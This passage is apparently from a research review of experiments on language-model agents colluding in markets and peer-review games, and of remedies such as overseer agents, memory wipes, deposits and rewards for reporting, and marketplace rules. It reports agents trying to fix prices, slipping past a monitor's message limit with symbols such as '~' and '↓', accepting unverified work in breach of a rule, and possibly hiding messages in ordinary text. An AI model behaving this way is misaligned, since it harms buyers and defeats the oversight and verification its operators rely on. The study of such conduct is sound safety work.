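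Sellers with the channel scored significantly higher. Their asking prices rose above $90, which the study treats as the competitive price, and moved closer together over time. The effect on actual trades is less clear. The last column of the table is the sellers' total profit divided by their average profit per lot, so it is only a rough guide.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Approximate trades |
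|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and oversight | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, oversight and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The margins of error for the first two prices overlap, so the difference of $2.81 could be due to chance. Sellers with the channel also earned less in total, because they held out for prices that buyers often refused. On these figures, the buyers' total gain fell from about $980 to $410, mostly because fewer deals went through. Profits varied a lot between sessions, so these amounts are uncertain too.

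The $90 benchmark is doubtful because supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100, with five sellers each wanting to sell one lot and five buyers each wanting to buy one. Since every seller can already sell their only lot, none gains by undercutting. A price above $90 shows that sellers bargained well, which they could have done without suppressing competition. The scores for the sellers' reasoning are better evidence of attempted coordination than the prices.

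*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) used a market of eleven buyers and eleven sellers whose price limits ranged from $0.75 to $3.25. Supply equalled demand only at the competitive price of $2.00, with six trades a round. Human traders in a 1962 experiment got close to that price within five rounds. In the last round, their prices typically differed from it by 3.5%, compared with 12% for agents running on GPT-5.4 mini, 16% for GPT-5.4 and 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

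These agents had no chat channel. GPT-5.4 agents ended at an average price of $1.82, below the benchmark, and Gemini agents at $2.24, above it, which fits poor trading better than collusion among sellers. GPT-5.4 agents often improved their offers by one cent at a time and completed an average of only two to four of the six trades per round. The earlier study had treated one-cent price cuts as a possible sign that sellers wanted to coordinate, but ordinary haggling between language models may produce the same pattern.

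In the metals market, sellers running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were more willing to lower their price to close a deal, and averaged $88.63, compared with $91.44 for GPT-4.1. A mix of three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers averaged $89.37 but earned the highest total profit. The margins of error overlap here too, so the experiment provides little evidence that mixing models protects buyers.

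### An overseer and a chief executive

In some sessions, the sellers' instructions included a warning that the exchange was monitoring their messages and that they would lose their trading licence if they colluded. An overseer agent read every message and scored it for collusion. Once any message received the highest score, no seller could send more than five characters at a time for the rest of the session.

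Some sellers still tried to coordinate by sending "~", apparently to suggest holding prices steady, or "↓" to suggest lowering them. But the average price fell to $86.24, and this time the margins of error do not overlap with those for unsupervised sellers. The experiment changed the warning, the monitoring and the message limit together, so the effect of the limit alone is unknown. The price was slightly lower than when sellers had no channel at all, so the warning may account for part of the drop.

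In other sessions, an added message from the seller's chief executive said that management was tracking the average price of the seller's trades and would "decommission" a seller that did not maintain healthy margins. Prices rose to about $96, and adding oversight hardly changed them.

This is good evidence that an owner's instructions can outweigh a warning from the exchange. It is weaker evidence of collusion, because a seller judged on average price rather than total profit can do well on its own by refusing every low-priced sale. These sellers traded perhaps 23 lots out of a possible 150.

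### Collusion that has already formed

An operator may notice a problem only after its agents have been coordinating for some time. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested which changes still help at that point. The experiment used a game by Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), who, as Cahyono reports, found collusion in 94% of runs across ten models. The game is about checking work rather than setting prices. In each episode, two agents go through these steps:

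1. Each tests a different piece of code and records whether it has a bug.
2. They exchange evidence in two rounds of messages of up to 200 characters.
3. Each accepts or rejects the other's work. A rule says that they may accept only after seeing the other's complete log.
4. An agent gets 10 points if its verdict on the other's work was right, and another 10 if the other's verdict on its own work was right.

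The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and never fit in the messages, so an agent that follows the rule has to reject everything. But the work is usually sound, and accepting it usually earns more points. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept.

Each pair played until both agents had accepted for the second time. Cahyono then saved the pair's history and resumed it several times, making one change each time. Resuming the same history, rather than comparing separate groups of pairs, rules out the possibility that one group had formed stronger habits. Every version has the same past and the same tasks ahead, so only the change and randomness in the models' output can make them differ. Using fifteen histories per model averages out some of that randomness.

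The table shows how often both agents accepted in the next four or five episodes.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops with notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
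| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward was necessary to start the collusion, since the two agents in a pair never both accepted if they had never received one. But ending the reward did little to stop the collusion. One Gemini agent wrote in its reasoning, "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn", and then accepted.

The penalty was a weak test of punishment. Accepting sound work added 10 points and subtracted 10, and rejecting it added nothing, so both choices had a net score of zero. The audit message, which named the violation, had a much larger effect on GPT-6-Luna than the lost points did.

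The agents' memory of past episodes mattered most in whether they kept colluding. In a small trial with GPT-6-Luna, agents that could remember only their last two episodes stopped colluding as soon as the reward ended. Agents that remembered five stopped gradually, as the rewarded episodes dropped out of their memory. Ten episodes after the reward ended, agents with their full history still colluded in 72% of episodes.

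### A new partner

Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a copy that had no memory of the game. When the reward had stopped, the new agent never accepted unverified work, so the pair no longer colluded. The remaining agent still accepted it in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna that it had a new partner made no difference.

When the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. Within five episodes, collusion had formed again in 15 of 30 runs with GPT-6-Luna, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded again in every run in both conditions. Collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs when the newcomer was a different model.

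Q-learning programs collude much less with new partners than with the ones they trained with. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in Calvano and colleagues' pricing market, switched off their learning and gave them new partners. The collusion index, here calculated from prices, fell from 67% to 13%. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, also found that collusion vanished outside the training pair and did not return with further play. Each program has learned how to respond to the prices its own partner tends to set, and a new partner sets different prices.

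Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also question whether these programs punish each other at all. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival cut its price after the other program was forced to raise its own, much as it did after a forced cut. A single round of undercutting usually lost money, as in the original experiment, but the best possible response to a rival with a fixed strategy raised profits by 17.5% on average. The programs had kept prices high because they never found this response, so the rival's price cuts were not much of a deterrent.

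A language-model agent's habits depend less on its partner than a Q-learning program's do. The agents in Cahyono's game had learned that a short summary was good enough, and they could apply that with any partner. Changing partners is therefore a better remedy for Q-learning programs than for language models, though even Q-learning programs may learn to collude in ways that survive the change. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that programs with a more restricted set of strategies could collude with new partners, so buyers could lose this protection if firms choose similar simple designs.

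### Introducing a rule late

The most reliable late remedy that left the agents' memories unchanged was making the rule possible to follow. Cahyono lifted the message limit so that complete logs could get through, and planted faults in one agent's work. The colluding agents read the logs and accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. In a separate trial, the rule required GPT-6-Luna agents to see only the last line of the test results before accepting work. Their partners nearly always sent that line, and the agents never accepted work without it.

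An operator can therefore introduce a rule late and still expect agents to follow it, provided they can get their work done within it. Removing one offender or ending a bonus is less promising. Wiping the agents' memories worked every time, but a marketplace usually can't do that because the agents' notes belong to the firms that run the agents. The marketplace could delete the chat history it stores, which ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna but had no effect on DeepSeek.

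The 200-character message limit in this experiment helped cause collusion by making an honest check impossible, whereas a very short limit in the metals market was part of an attempt to stop collusion. A platform that restricts messages should first make sure that agents can still send whatever its other rules require.

"Collusion" is a strong word for what these agents did. When an auditor asked whether the full log had arrived, none of the colluding GPT-6-Luna agents lied, although their partner lost 10 points when they told the truth. When their partner admitted that an answer might be wrong, they accepted only 2 of the 27 answers that were wrong. Agents that overcharge customers might react differently to a rule introduced late, especially since high prices stay profitable until the rule changes that.

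Cahyono tried to find out, but the market trials gave no usable answer. In the pricing market used by Fish and colleagues, collusion formed in three of five runs. New agents started near the highest price allowed, which was above the monopoly price, so replacing a seller ended the collusion by raising prices. Garra's random new seller lowered the prices set by language models, but it joined the two existing sellers rather than replacing one.

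### Deposits and rewards for reporting

Human cartels often collapse because a member reports the others. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*). In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a similar incentive into a system of AI agents that share physical work.

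Every agent pays a deposit when it joins. An agent that reports a planned collusion before any damage occurs receives the other colluders' deposits. With five colluders and deposits of 1,000 each, the reporting agent gets 4,000, as much as it would earn from 40 tasks. To make the report, it must put down another deposit, which it loses if the system's manager rejects the accusation. A digital signature proves that one of the agents sent the report without showing which one.

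In simulations with ten agents, all ten colluded when there was no deposit. With the models' randomness turned off, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000 and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 2,000. With more randomness, collusion fell close to zero for all the models only at deposits of 3,000 to 4,000.

Anonymity and the reward for reporting also mattered. At a deposit of 1,000, removing anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63% to 85%. Without a reward for reporting, its rate was back up to 53% at a deposit of 4,000, so a large potential loss was not enough by itself.

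These collusion rates are the most useful results, because the models chose what to do. In the simulations that measured how well the whole system worked, the researchers decided in advance that one colluder would report. Those runs show that the system recovers after a report, but not whether agents would report.

The scheme still depends on detection. The manager checks an accusation by watching whether the accused agents do what the report described, so an honest reporter loses its deposit if they change their plans. Reporting also works best against an explicit plan. Idowu and colleagues point out that agents whose prices have drifted upwards together may not recognise this as collusion, and so may have nothing to report.

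### Five proposals for agent marketplaces

Idowu and colleagues also collect rules that a platform could build in from the start. They did not run experiments on these proposals, but other studies have tested something close to most of them.

| Proposal | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot moves, made without seeing what others are doing at that moment | Q-learning and language-model sellers that set prices simultaneously | Prices were still high |
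| Messages limited to what the task needs | Five-character limit in the metals market | Prices fell, but the sellers also faced a warning and monitoring |
| Delayed or averaged feedback | Q-learning programs that saw only a rival's average price | Little collusion, if they updated at different times |
| Changing names | Human bidders in the FCC's auctions | Less targeted retaliation |
| Regular turnover of agents | New partners for Q-learning programs and language models | Collusion collapsed among the former but often returned among the latter |

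The first proposal is based on sealed-bid auctions and shares their weakness when the same agents meet repeatedly. Acting simultaneously can even help some learning programs coordinate.

Delayed feedback may not be enough either, as the Danish concrete prices showed, and averaged feedback helps only if it covers enough sellers. Idowu and colleagues also suggest showing each agent a different part of the market. In the closest test of this idea, by Keppo and colleagues, language-model sellers charged much less when only one of them could see the other's past prices.

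Changing names stops an agent from rewarding or punishing a particular rival, but it doesn't work in a market with two sellers, because each knows who the other is. In larger markets, a seller with an unusual pricing pattern may still be recognisable.

Turnover has a good precedent in human markets. Idowu and colleagues cite a study of French mobile phone companies, in which the three existing networks had avoided offering cheap plans that would compete with their own expensive ones. When a fourth company, Free Mobile, entered in 2012, all three launched budget brands. But Free Mobile had its own reasons to compete, while a new copy of the same language model may learn from its partner.

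Idowu and colleagues raise several objections to such rules, the most important being that agents also need to cooperate for good reasons. Two delivery agents may have to agree who takes which route, and a rule against free-form messages could slow their work or make it impossible. Limits on communication can also make it harder to report collusion, which would weaken schemes like the one with deposits.

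Another objection is that agents may replace a lost channel with another, such as the timing or order of their actions. In Keppo and colleagues' study, a larger model led a smaller one to a high price without messages. Language models can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and limits on length or format may not prevent this. Idowu and colleagues therefore expect that platforms will have to revise their rules from time to time.

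New identities are also easy to create. The owner of a banned agent can change it slightly and register it again with a clean record. A platform can still change names regularly, as proposed, because it can hide identities from other agents while keeping track of them itself, as the FCC did with its bidders. A deposit would also help, because every new identity would then cost money.

### Who could set the rules

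The operator of a marketplace is the obvious candidate to adopt the five proposals. It designs the message fields, decides when offers take effect and chooses who may join, so it could adopt all five without inspecting any agent. But an operator that earns a commission on sales may have a financial reason not to. Operators also compete with each other. Idowu and colleagues warn that platforms and countries with lighter rules may attract more business, so an operator that acts alone could lose sellers to one that does nothing.

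A company that runs a team of agents for its own work is in a simpler position because it controls their messages, rewards and memories, and it suffers much of the harm when they approve each other's mistakes. It could use every remedy that Cahyono tested, including wiping memories.

Some AI sellers don't use a marketplace. Keppo and colleagues mention Project Vend, in which Anthropic let its Claude model set prices in a small shop, and Delta's announcement that it uses generative AI for some domestic fares. Nobody runs the market in which neighboring shops compete. Airlines, however, do have shared infrastructure, and the 1994 decree shows that a court can restrict what a fare database distributes, whatever software sets the fares.

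Public authorities can reach further, but their powers differ. The SEC can approve or reject the rules of American stock exchanges, and it has both approved and rejected speed bumps. A legislature can bind a whole industry, as New York did with landlords' pricing software. Antitrust authorities are in a harder position because American law on price fixing still requires an agreement. Keppo and colleagues quote a senior Justice Department official's warning about "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement", but such cartels might not involve an agreement.

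It is also unclear who should answer for a breach. The candidates Idowu and colleagues list are the developer of the model, the firm that adapted it and the platform where it traded. A rule for the marketplace avoids part of this problem, because the operator can refuse a forbidden message or a badly timed offer without first deciding who is at fault. Idowu and colleagues leave open what should happen when the agents, their owners and the platform are in different countries.
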